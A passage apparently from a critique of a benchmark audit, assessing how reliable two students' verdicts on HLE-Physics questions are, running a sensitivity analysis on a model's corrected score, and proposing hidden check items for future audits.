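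On HLE-Physics, two students agreed on 60 of 84 questions. In most of their labels, they blamed the question or answer key, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published counts do not allow an exact correction for this, but if the two students used each label at the same rate as each other, a kappa-type score, which adjusts for chance agreement, would lie between about −0.12 and 0.36. Such scores tend to be low when labels are this lopsided, but even 0.36 is poor support for individual verdicts.

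The main finding is less fragile than that suggests. In 13 of the 24 disagreements, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model. If the model was at fault in all 13, and all those questions should have stayed in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected score would be about 71% instead of 79%, still far above the original 47%.

Shared mistakes are a bigger worry, because the students saw an AI model's preliminary review before deciding, and it could have pushed both of them towards the same wrong verdict. They may also have expected to find faults in questions that a leading model had failed five times. The auditors of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt were better protected against this because their instructions told them to outline their own approach before reading any official solution, but each question had only one reviewer.

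Future audits could test the auditors at little extra cost by including hidden items like those in *DeepFact*. Some of these should be sound questions that the model answered correctly, because auditors who rejected many of them would exaggerate the error rate.
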